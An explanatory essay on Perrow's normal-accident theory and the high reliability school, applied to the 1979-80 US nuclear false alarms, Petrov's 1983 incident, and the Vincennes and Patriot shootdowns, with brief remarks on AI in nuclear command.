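# Normal-accident theory applied to AI in military and nuclear systems

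## What Perrow's theory of normal accidents says

Normal accident theory explains why certain technologies have serious accidents even when competent people run them with care. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, in an article, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), and a book, *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated 1999). He argued that in some systems the parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned, and trouble spreads faster than people can work out what is happening. In his view, such systems will eventually have an accident that no amount of training, backup equipment or good management would have prevented. Scholars of military affairs applied the theory to nuclear weapons. More recently, analysts have applied it to AI in nuclear command and to autonomous weapons, which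 select and attack targets without further human approval once activated.

Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they belong to the system's design. The word misleads many readers into thinking the accidents are common, but Perrow said outright that they are uncommon, writing, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once."

### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

In a reactor like the one at Three Mile Island, water under high pressure circulates through the core in a sealed primary loop. It heats water in a separate secondary loop, producing the steam that drives the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, normally part water and part steam, keeps the pressure in the primary loop steady, and a relief valve on top of it opens if the pressure gets too high.

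At about 4 a.m. the pumps that fed the secondary loop stopped. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* (2022), leaves open whether the cause was mechanical or electrical. The timings that follow are from Hamilton (1980), *Managing Nuclear Reactor Accidents*, which compiled a chronology from the NRC's own investigation and an industry analysis. For the first 13 seconds the automatic equipment worked as designed. The turbine shut down, pressure rose in the primary loop, and the relief valve opened at about 4 seconds. At about 9 seconds the reactor shut itself down, which ended the chain reaction, but the core still needed water because radioactive decay continued to produce heat. At 13 seconds the pressure had dropped far enough that the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open.

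A light in the control room indicated that the valve was closed. Perrow explains that the light was connected to the command, so it showed only that a signal to close had been sent, not whether the valve had closed.

Meanwhile emergency pumps had started up to feed the secondary loop, but closed valves blocked the water. Staff had shut those valves for a test two days earlier and apparently never reopened them. Maintenance tags hung over the indicator lights, and the operators took about eight minutes to find the problem and open the valves, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*. A week later the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) put the closed valves first in a list of six failures. They were probably the least important of the six, since Hamilton judged that they did not make the accident substantially worse.

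A decision 4 minutes and 40 seconds into the accident made it worse. High-pressure injection pumps had come on automatically at about two minutes to force cold water into the reactor. The operators switched one off and throttled the other because the water level in the pressurizer was rising, and their training stressed that it must never fill up. A full pressurizer cannot absorb the pressure shocks that break pipes. The operators also took the high level to mean that water covered the core. But steam pockets were forming elsewhere in the loop, and the pressurizer level no longer tracked the amount of water in the reactor. No gauge measured the water over the core directly. The NRC explains that one had seemed unnecessary because the vessel was always full in normal operation.

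After an hour and a quarter, the coolant pumps began to vibrate, and the operators turned off two of the four to protect them, then the other two half an hour later. The core overheated. According to the National Academies, a shift supervisor who arrived two hours into the accident concluded within twenty minutes that the relief valve had stuck open, and he closed a second valve to seal the leak. Hamilton puts that moment at 2 hours 18 minutes; the local group TMIA, in *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, says 2 hours 22. By then about 32,000 gallons of coolant (120,000 litres) had escaped, over a third of what the system held. The supervisor may have found the problem because he had not spent the previous two hours working from the wrong explanation.

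The core partially melted. The NRC describes the accident as the most serious in the history of US commercial nuclear power, though the small releases of radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

### Component failure accidents and system accidents

The reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, blamed the operators, and the President's Commission that investigated the accident mostly did too. Perrow disagreed. Some of the manufacturer's own experts had shared the operators' fear of a full pressurizer, and the operators had to decide whether to cut back the water before anyone could know that doing so was wrong.

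Perrow instead sorted accidents by the path that the damage takes. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail, and the failures are "linked in an anticipated sequence". A system accident, his other name for a normal accident, involves "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures". Parts here include designs, procedures and operators as well as machinery. If a crane drops its load on a boiler, the result may be dreadful, but it is a component failure accident because the crane operator could see the boiler and knew what a falling load would do to it. Three Mile Island was a system accident because a stuck valve, a misleading light, a missing gauge and a sound training rule combined in a way that the people in the control room could not understand.

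Perrow estimated that system accidents are a small minority of all accidents. American nuclear utilities filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year. *Book Review* (Piccard, 2011), written for students at Ohio University, gives Perrow's estimates that about a tenth of these reports described accidents rather than minor incidents, and that 5 to 10 percent of those accidents were system accidents. That makes 15 to 30 system accidents a year, nearly all of them harmless to the public.

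Perrow's own article describes an earlier incident that complicates his leading case, Three Mile Island. In September 1977 the same kind of relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also throttled the injection pumps, but the plant was running at about 9 percent of capacity and they found the valve in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote a memo urging the company to warn every plant with this equipment, but it was passed around the company and reached none of the plants. An engineer at another utility had separately described the whole sequence on paper. Some people had therefore foreseen the interaction, and one could fairly call Three Mile Island a failure to pass on a warning. Perrow replies that the industry had far too many warnings to keep track of, and that an operator would have had to remember the right memo and also know that this was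 the accident it described. That seems right to me as a defense of the operators, but it is weaker as a defense of the manufacturer, because Babcock & Wilcox had the memo for well over a year before the accident and sent it out promptly afterward.

### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Two properties make a system prone to accidents of this kind. The first, interactive complexity, is the degree to which parts can affect each other in unplanned, unfamiliar or invisible ways. It can come from parts that sit close together, components that serve several functions, instruments that give only indirect readings, or processes that nobody fully understands. Perrow illustrates it with a tanker, the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a submerged wreck in the Mississippi. The gash lay where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked past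 a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. Nobody had designed a connection between the oil tank and the engine room, and the crew could not have known that one now existed.

Complexity in this sense has little to do with sophistication. A fighter aircraft factory is intricate, but its steps follow one another in a visible order, which Perrow calls linear interaction. Even in the most complex systems, most interactions are linear. Piccard estimates that perhaps 90 percent of interactions are linear in a complex system, compared with 99 percent in a linear one, and this small difference greatly changes the odds of a system accident.

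A tightly coupled system has so little slack that a change in one part affects the next before anyone can intervene. Processes cannot wait, steps must happen in a fixed order, only one method will work, and there is little spare material or staff. Any buffer has to be built in from the start, because people will have no time to improvise one. Perrow notes that the steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes for those in rival designs.

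He set the two properties at right angles to make a chart:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant, nuclear weapons |
| **Loose coupling** | Post office | University |

Trouble at a dam moves fast, but along a path that engineers understand. A university has many unexpected interactions between departments, students and funders, but it can absorb them because almost everything can wait. Only systems in the top right corner of the chart combine unexpected interactions with trouble that spreads quickly. Positions on the chart are a matter of degree, and Perrow placed some systems, such as junior colleges, near the middle.

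### Who should decide, and why safety devices can hurt

Systems that combine complex interactions with tight coupling also create a dilemma about authority. Operators must be able to use their own judgment when parts interact in unforeseen ways, because no manual covers the case. But they must also follow drilled procedures under central direction when trouble spreads in seconds, because one improvised action will upset other parts before anyone can check it. A dam can be run with central control and a university with local discretion, but a nuclear plant needs both at once, and Perrow thought no organization could fully provide both.

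Events after Three Mile Island partly support Perrow's argument. Babcock & Wilcox issued new instructions that favored keeping the injection pumps running. Several months later, operators at another plant followed them, with dangerous results, and engineers revised the rule back toward the old one. Either centrally issued rule could be wrong, depending on the type of accident, and Perrow argues that operators could not always tell which type they faced.

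Perrow accepted that safety devices, such as a second pump, another alarm or an automatic shutdown, prevent many accidents. But each device is also a new part, with its own ways of failing and its own connections to the rest of the system. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, a safety committee insisted on adding pieces of zirconium sheet metal. The flow of coolant tore loose one piece, which was not on the blueprints. It blocked the coolant's path, and some of the fuel melted.

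Backups are also vulnerable to what engineers call common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts at once. Perrow draws on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who found that designers often added complexity to prevent common-mode failures and so created new ones. A safety device can also change how people behave. According to a 1985 review of the book in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, Perrow found that technical fixes in shipping raised the pressure to produce and left the social costs of accidents unchanged.

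Whether a given safeguard does more harm than good depends on the device and can't be inferred from any of this. The relief valve at Three Mile Island was itself a safeguard, and the plant needed it.

### Tolerate, restrict, abandon

For policy Perrow drew a second chart, which plots a system's potential for catastrophe against the cost of doing without it. He divided it into three classes:

- Tolerate and improve: chemical plants, air traffic control, mining, highway safety.
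- Restrict: some marine transport and DNA research.
- Abandon: nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

Perrow's classification of a system depends on more than its complexity and coupling. Chemical plants are complex and tightly coupled, but he would keep them because their accidents kill fewer people and they would be expensive for society to replace. He also gave great weight to who the victims are, because bystanders and future generations never agreed to the risk. The *Columbia Journal* review quotes him describing nuclear weapons as a system with catastrophic potential for both groups.

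Perrow's conclusion that nuclear weapons should be abandoned depends on how he weighed the alternatives as well as on his theory of accidents. Someone who believes that the weapons prevent large wars will see far more harm in giving them up than he did, and can accept everything he says about accidents but still reject that conclusion. Perrow called his own weighing "impressionistic".

### The high reliability school

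Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, started from the opposite observation, that some organizations run hazardous, complex and fast-moving technology and hardly ever have a disaster. They studied American nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Roberts proposed a rough test for what they called a high reliability organization. An organization qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically on tens of thousands of occasions and did not.

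The researchers attributed these records to constant training, overlapping checks, quick reporting of small errors and treating every anomaly as a sign of a larger problem. Their answer to the dilemma of authority was that such organizations follow the chain of command in routine work, but in an emergency let whoever knows most about the problem decide, regardless of rank. If people can train themselves to switch between the two modes, an organization doesn't have to choose one.

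Both schools agree that complexity and tight coupling can produce a system accident, but they disagree about whether good organization can keep the risk low indefinitely. Aircraft carriers are the best evidence that it can, because their flight decks are crowded and dangerous, and seconds matter. But carrier crews also get immediate feedback on their decisions every day, which the operators of a system built for a rare emergency do not. Air traffic control is less clear as evidence, because Perrow himself cites it as a system in which better organization and technical fixes reduced both complexity and coupling. The good record of one plant, Diablo Canyon, is weak evidence about an accident that might happen once in many decades. The high-reliability researchers also chose their cases for their success, so it is hard to know whether less successful organizations had the same habits. Scott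 Sagan later tested both schools' theories against the record of American nuclear weapons.

### Can the theory be wrong?

The standard objection to Perrow is that no evidence could count against his theory. An accident confirms the theory, and a long period without one only means that the accident has yet to happen. Perrow did argue this way. When asked why there had been so few accidents like Three Mile Island, he answered, according to the *Columbia Journal* review's summary, that they had not had time to occur. The updated edition of his book included a postscript on the Y2K problem, the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. When little happened, MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* suggested two explanations, neither of which counts against the theory: people had heeded Perrow's warnings, or the whole thing had been hype.

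No instrument measures complexity or coupling, and Perrow placed systems on his chart by judgment. In his 1981 article he still used "tightly coupled" to mean "highly interactive", and he separated the two properties only in his later book. Later users of the theory also have to rely on judgment. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), for example, considers many health care organizations complex but only hospitals tightly coupled. An analyst who already knows that a system has failed can easily find complexity in it.

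Perrow once made a numerical forecast, in 1981, when he counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents in American nuclear power before Three Mile Island and expected about sixteen more within five years. His category was loose enough that it is hard to say what would have refuted him. In 1985 the NRC made a more precise forecast, giving at least even odds of an American accident more severe than Three Mile Island by 2005, and no such accident occurred. A single miss at such odds doesn't refute anyone, but four decades without a worse accident in the United States fit better with the high reliability school than with Perrow's tone in 1981.

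The best reply concedes that no one can test whether accidents are "inevitable" by studying a single system, and defends the mechanism instead. After an accident, investigators can establish whether the designers had foreseen the path that the damage took, whether the operators understood it at the time, and how long they had to act. The answers can count against Perrow's theory, as they did for the Fermi reactor accident, which he classed as a component failure accident although it happened at a nuclear plant and began with a safety device. The theory also implies that system accidents should become rarer if engineers loosen the coupling or simplify the interactions, as Perrow believed had happened in air traffic control. Jason Collins observes in his review, *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, that such loosening looks difficult in most of the systems Perrow examined, which limits how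 often anyone can run the comparison. A different explanation may also fit some cases better, and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding has proposed one for military software that starts from how armed forces acquire and develop it.

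## False alarms in nuclear warning systems

A nuclear warning system must detect an attack within minutes and almost never report one that is not happening. The American system gave several false alarms in 1979 and 1980, and the Soviet system gave one in September 1983. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, used the American false alarms as part of his test of Perrow's normal-accident theory against high reliability theory.

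In the American system, satellites looked for the heat of rocket motors and ground radars then tracked the missiles, so that sensors relying on different physics could check each other. The data went to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD sent its analysis to the Pentagon's command center, that center's backup in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the newer radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles also sent data directly to all four command posts.

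In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) put the flight time of a Soviet land-based missile at about 30 minutes. A missile from a submarine could arrive sooner. When something doubtful appeared, duty officers at the four posts held a conference call, known as a missile display conference, to compare what they saw. If the doubt persisted, a threat assessment conference brought in senior commanders and started measures to protect the forces. The last step, a missile attack conference, would have brought in the president, but none had ever taken place. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the officers held 3,703 routine display conferences, almost seven a day, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Four events led to a threat assessment conference.

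### 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, officers at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon saw a massive Soviet attack on their screens. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a guide to the declassified records, the NORAD computers that handled real warnings were also running software that simulated such an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, and *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) repeats that explanation. But investigators could not reproduce the failure, and in March 1980 General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, was still unsure whether a person, the computer or both had caused it.

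NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the plane from which the president would direct a nuclear war took off without him. The test data ran for three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, and eight minutes passed before NORAD said it was confident that no attack was under way.

The alarm was hard to dismiss because the simulation resembled a real attack and appeared on screens in Colorado, Nebraska and Washington. All the screens received it from the same source, a common-mode failure that made their agreement look like confirmation. Officers had to rely on the satellites and radars, which showed no launches. Wright also credits the fairly low political tension of the time.

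Testing and live warning shared one set of computers, a good example of what Perrow meant by interactive complexity. But as with the memo about the relief valve at Davis-Besse, some people had foreseen the danger in outline. NORAD officers told Senator Hart when he visited that staff had asked for a separate computer for testing and been turned down for "lack of funds". After the alarm, the Air Force paid $16 million for a separate test site.

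Jeffrey Ding gives a different account in *Machine Failing*, writing that simulated training data entered the computer at the same time as a momentary circuit failure in a ground station. That would make November 1979 a textbook case of two independent failures coinciding. But Hart and Goldwater name only the simulated data, as do congressional auditors in GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Both reports attribute the alarms of June 1980 to a faulty circuit in NORAD's communications equipment. A White House fact sheet also distinguishes the two causes; Brzezinski (1980), President Carter's national security adviser, forwarded it two days after the first June alarm. Ding seems to have merged two events, unless he has evidence of a separate fault in November that the official accounts omit.

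Writers disagree about the date of a telephone call warning Brzezinski of a Soviet attack. His military assistant, William Odom, woke him at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom told him that other warning systems showed no attack. Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, told the story in his memoirs and attributed the false alarm to exercise tapes, which points to November 1979. The National Security Archive's guide also dates the call to that month, as does IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). Kimball (2019), another version of the same article, dates it to 3 June 1980.

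June seems more likely. The 3 June alarm lasted from about 2:25 to 3 a.m. Washington time, and a later National Security Archive posting quotes Odom as saying he listened to that night's conference call. The June fault wrote the digit 2 over zeros, which could easily have produced 2,200, though not the 250 in Odom's first call. According to the same posting, the November screens showed 1,400 missiles.

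### 3 and 6 June 1980

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a filler message to show that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a 46-cent chip in a communications device began randomly turning some of those zeros into 2s, so different posts received different numbers. Officers at NORAD could not see the errors because they had no display of what the equipment was sending.

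On 28 May two of the posts briefly showed thousands of missiles, for six seconds at SAC. Nobody called a conference, though NORAD began a technical investigation. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from the declassified documents, gives roughly this sequence for the morning of 3 June, in Washington time:

- 2:25: SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles, and 200 of them eighteen seconds later.
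- 2:27: SAC orders its bomber and tanker crews to board and start their engines.
- 2:28: NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything. SAC's screen clears, and the crews shut down their engines but stay aboard.
- 2:31: SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles.
- 2:37: The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles.
- 2:39: The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference.
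- 2:49: The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference.
- 2:51: The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off.
- 2:54: NORAD formally declares that there is no threat.
- 2:58: SAC ends its alert, a minute after the conference closes.

Defense Secretary Brown told Carter in a memorandum, *False Missile Alerts* (1980), that officers had recognized the warning as false within two or three minutes. According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers had three reasons: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the screens at different posts disagreed. In November, only the first of these reasons had been available.

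The alert nevertheless lasted half an hour. According to Senators Hart and Goldwater, the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference automatically triggered protective measures, which put an aircraft in the air for several hours. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* calls the senators' explanation "way too generous", since the officers could have ended the incident much earlier. Their checklists gave them no way to record that they distrusted the display and did not know why it was malfunctioning. A call to NORAD might resolve even less of the uncertainty if an AI program had produced the display. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, has a similar worry about false confidence in AI-processed information.

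SAC had deliberately left its duty officer little slack. The officer had orders to alert the crews on any indication of attack, because bombers on the ground needed every available minute to escape. On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration as before to find the fault, and the false missile warnings returned. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again, although NORAD had been looking for the error for three days. The officers ended that day's display conference after four minutes, but SAC kept its alert going for 17.

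The alarms of June 1980 fit Perrow's definition of a system accident fairly well, though they did little damage. The faulty chip could cause an alarm only because the test message looked like an attack warning, NORAD could not see its own outgoing messages, and SAC acted on a single source. The test message was itself a safeguard, used to check the communication lines. Engineers later changed its format and installed a display of outgoing messages at NORAD. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds under most conditions.

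The chip also does not fully explain the false alarms. A fault that writes 2s cannot account for the 9,000 missiles shown on one screen on 28 May or the six shown on another on 6 June. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again.

GAO expected some false alarms to recur because no designer can allow for every exception, such as a Soviet training launch in March 1980 whose path seemed to lead toward the United States. But it called the November and June failures "preventable", and the repairs were straightforward once engineers knew what to fix. That distinction is awkward for Perrow's theory. However, GAO's 1985 testimony, summarized in its *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, reported that NORAD had addressed the known problems and that false events had continued. Each failure may have been preventable even if no one could have prevented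 them all.

### Sagan's test

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan worked out what each school would predict about the American nuclear forces and compared those predictions with the historical record.

| | High reliability school | Perrow |
|---|---|---|
| **Priorities** | Leaders can put safety first | Safety competes with other goals |
| **Redundancy** | Backups make a reliable whole from unreliable parts | Backups add interactions, hide faults and encourage risk-taking |
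| **Authority** | Training and shared culture let people on the spot decide well | No organization can be both centralized and decentralized enough |
| **Learning** | Organizations learn from trial and error | Blame, secrecy and poor reporting get in the way |

Sagan considered the safety of American nuclear weapons a hard test for Perrow's theory, because if the rival high reliability school was right anywhere, it should have been right there. American leaders badly wanted to avoid an accidental nuclear war, and the armed forces had money, discipline and close control over how their members trained and lived. Since no accidental war had occurred, Sagan studied close calls and how organizations behaved before and after them. He concentrated on the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the crash of a nuclear-armed bomber in Greenland in 1968, and the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

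Scott Sagan found several close calls in the Cuban missile crisis that had stayed almost unknown for decades. On 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that sounded at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring error triggered the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off instead. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

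On October 28, 1962, radar operators in Moorestown, New Jersey, reported to NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. They had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. NORAD learned that the report was false when no explosion occurred. In 1979, NORAD was again running simulated attacks on equipment that handled live warnings.

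Sagan concluded that the record favored Perrow. The dangerous interactions were of the kind Perrow had described, and they had occurred in organizations that the high reliability school would have expected to prevent them. But while Sagan could search for close calls, he had no comparable way to count the times when training and good habits stopped trouble before anyone recorded it. His evidence is therefore strong against the claim that these organizations had become nearly free of error, but weaker as a measure of how dangerous they were.

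### Backups that created danger

Sagan's best evidence about redundancy came from the Greenland crash. The United States had a large warning radar at Thule, a likely first target of a Soviet attack. SAC therefore kept a B-52 bomber circling nearby so that its crew could report whether the base had been destroyed if communications failed. On 21 January 1968, a cabin fire forced the crew to bail out, and the aircraft crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The bombs' conventional explosives detonated and scattered plutonium, but no nuclear explosion followed.

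Sagan asked what commanders in the United States would have seen if the bomber had hit the base or one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion there. They would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same moment, as they would have expected in a Soviet attack. The bomber, which SAC had put there to prevent a misunderstanding, could therefore have caused one.

But redundancy helped during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when officers could dismiss the warnings because they also had direct feeds from the satellites and radars. Those feeds did not pass through NORAD's computers, so a computer fault could not corrupt them. The bomber over Thule was less independent, because it flew so close to the radar that a single accident could have destroyed both. Sagan's case therefore supports checking whether a backup is independent, not distrusting backups in general. He later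 applied the same reasoning to security guards, since each extra guard is also another possible insider threat.

### Interests, blame and failed learning

Sagan also gave more weight than Perrow had to conflicts of interest inside organizations. A president may want safety above all, but missile wing officers want their missiles ready and bomber commanders want their crews in the air. During the Cuban missile crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, whose organization rewarded readiness, bypassed some of the usual launch safeguards to rush the first Minuteman missiles into service.

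The same interests affect what gets reported. Commanders who admit that a system is badly designed invite blame, and secrecy makes it easier not to admit it. According to the National Security Archive, Sagan thought defense officials preferred to blame cheap chips or individuals who inserted the wrong tape, and had persuaded themselves that the system was "foolproof". After the November alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained privately to Carter, and Washington replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote in an internal memo that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Sagan later pointed out that the State Department's briefing to NATO wrongly attributed the launch of the fighters to an earlier alert.

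NORAD and the Air Force still learned something from the November alarm. NORAD launched no fighters in June 1980, and the Air Force built the test site it had refused to pay for. But these changes addressed only the previous failure. In March 1980 Hartinger assured his superiors that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition of November, and within three months a different fault in NORAD's equipment had twice sent crews running to their bombers. After the November alarm, nobody had investigated what else could put false missiles on a screen, or at least not thoroughly enough to notice that a routine test message looked like an attack.

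### Did the safeguards work?

No accidental nuclear war has occurred, and people caught the error in each of these cases. Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in a real sense the total system worked properly", because people in the system had corrected the electronic error. They also called the order for bomber crews to start their engines prudent, since it did not commit anyone to an attack. Brown told Carter that human safeguards would catch every false alert and that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action.

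High reliability theorists can add that the warning crews had plenty of practice. With almost seven routine conferences a day, they were more like aircraft carrier crews than reactor operators waiting for an emergency. But all of this practice was in dismissing harmless signals rather than recognizing a real attack. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the controllers could have coped if stray data had come just before a real attack.

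Sagan replied that the outcome depended on circumstances that no safeguard controlled. If a Soviet missile test had coincided with one of the alarms, or if the two countries had been in a crisis, officials might have launched the bombers or done something worse. The first coincidence was plausible, since a Soviet training launch had caused its own threat assessment conference only eleven weeks before the alarm of 3 June. Soviet officers might also have detected the American alert and raised their own. When journalists asked about such a chain reaction, an unnamed American defense official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

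The absence of an accidental war is weak evidence of safety. If the chance of one were 1 percent a year, which most people would consider intolerable, the chance of avoiding one for forty years would still be about two in three. For the same reason, Sagan cannot use the absence of war to claim that the true figure was anywhere near 1 percent. His reply is effective against Brown's "no chance", but Hart and Goldwater claimed only that the United States had not been close to war in June 1980. On the evidence of that month they were probably right, because the officers had several independent reasons to disbelieve the warnings and the president was never asked to decide anything.

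### 26 September 1983

Sagan drew his evidence from the United States, but the best-known case of a person overruling a nuclear warning system is Soviet. On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. Relations with the United States were very bad, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The system reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more. Petrov judged the warnings false and, by his later account as reported by IPS, refused to pass the alert on. UPI (2019) attributes the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

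Public records of this alarm are much thinner than the American ones, and the usual account depends heavily on what Petrov told journalists years later. By that account, he had only a few minutes. Soviet ground radars could not check the warning in that time because they could detect missiles only after they came over the horizon. The positions of the sun, clouds and satellite produced light that resembled a rocket's flame, so the system gave a false alarm even though no part had broken. The designers had not allowed for this combination.

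Petrov's decision gives some support to both sides. Defenders of human slack can point out that the Soviet designers had left a person between the satellites and the leadership, with enough time to think, and that Petrov used that time. He was an engineer who knew the system was new and had reason to distrust it, so he also fits the high reliability school's idea of letting the person who knows most decide. But his decision departed from what his post required, and according to his own later account, his superiors reprimanded him for gaps in his log. An organization that deliberately relied on expert judgment would have trained its other duty officers to use theirs, and there is little sign that this one did.

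It is also easy to exaggerate how much depended on Petrov. If he had passed the alert up, the Soviet leaders would still have had to decide whether to launch, and the radars would have shown nothing a few minutes later. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* repeats the popular version, in which Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, but adds that the truth is "a bit more complicated".

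Petrov's case is a stronger argument for building slack into a warning system than for trusting the person on duty. His reasoning worked because the false attack was implausibly small. An American officer who applied the same test on 9 November 1979, when the screen showed 1,400 missiles, would have concluded that the attack was real. That officer needed satellite and radar feeds that bypassed the faulty computer, and enough time to check them.

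## The Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns

The officers who dismissed the false missile warnings of June 1980 had several minutes and a separate set of sensors to consult, but air defense crews often have neither. In 1988 the captain of the American cruiser Vincennes decided to fire on an Iranian airliner four minutes after it appeared on the ship's radar. In 2003 an American Patriot missile crew had about one minute before they shot down a British jet. Some analysts treat these shootdowns as normal accidents in Perrow's sense. Others blame the habits of the organizations that ran the weapons, or decisions contractors made years earlier while writing the software.

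### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes* was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. The cruiser carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar, helps the crew classify them, and can automate the steps from tracking a target to firing a missile. The radar operators mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The crew fired two missiles, destroying the airliner and killing all 290 people aboard.

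William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, found that Aegis had supplied accurate data. Its altitude readings showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after takeoff, but the crew reported that it was descending toward the ship. The Navy and Congress attributed this mainly to human error under stress, particularly "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack overlook or misread evidence that does not fit.

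*Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding's study of military software accidents, collects explanations from later writers who examined the equipment more closely. The Aegis display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to compare altitudes from different moments and work out the change in his head or on a scratch pad during a fight. Someone may also have mistaken the aircraft's range, which was shrinking as it approached, for its altitude.

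Kristen Dotterway, a naval officer, proposed one explanation in a 1992 thesis that reconstructed the event. Aegis gave every radar contact a track number, and the *Vincennes* first listed the airliner as 4474. A nearby American ship, the USS *Sides*, had entered it as 4131. The system may have merged the two entries under 4131 and then given 4474 to an American naval aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. If so, a crew member who asked for an update on 4474 received correct information about the naval aircraft, which was descending, instead of the airliner.

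On that account, no part broke and nobody asked an unreasonable question, so the shootdown is a very good example of Perrow's interactive complexity. But the account is still a reconstruction, and Ding thinks the danger was predictable even if the account is right. He argues that specialists knew automatic renumbering carried risks, and that an alert to the operator would have dealt with this one. Dotterway herself blamed the poor interface between the system and its users. Still, a crew can be unable to see a danger that specialists understand, as happened to the operators at Three Mile Island.

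Software does not fully explain the shootdown. According to a *Newsweek* investigation that Ding cites, the officer who directed the ship's weapons was uncomfortable with computers and used his screen to hold sticky notes. Two other suggested causes would have remained even with a better display. Critics of Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the ship, argue that he created much of the time pressure himself by chasing Iranian gunboats, and Scott Sagan pointed to rules of engagement that made it easy to fire early.

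### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defense against missiles and aircraft. Its computers classify what the radar detects and show the results to the crew as icons on a screen. According to MIT Technology Review, the system also exchanges coded signals with friendly aircraft so they can identify themselves, a procedure called identification friend or foe (IFF).

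During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, according to a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. A crew following these orders would therefore fire at a friendly jet only if it mistook the jet for a missile.

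Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, reconstructs the two Patriot shootdowns. It dates the first to 24 March, while Ding gives 23 March. In that shootdown, the Patriot's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system should have corrected the mistake but failed. The battery was in a semi-autonomous mode and could not fire without a person's approval, but the operator accepted the classification and approved the launch, which killed both men in the Tornado.

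Two days after the first shootdown, by Ding's dating, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the F-16's pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. Pilots had become afraid of flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one.

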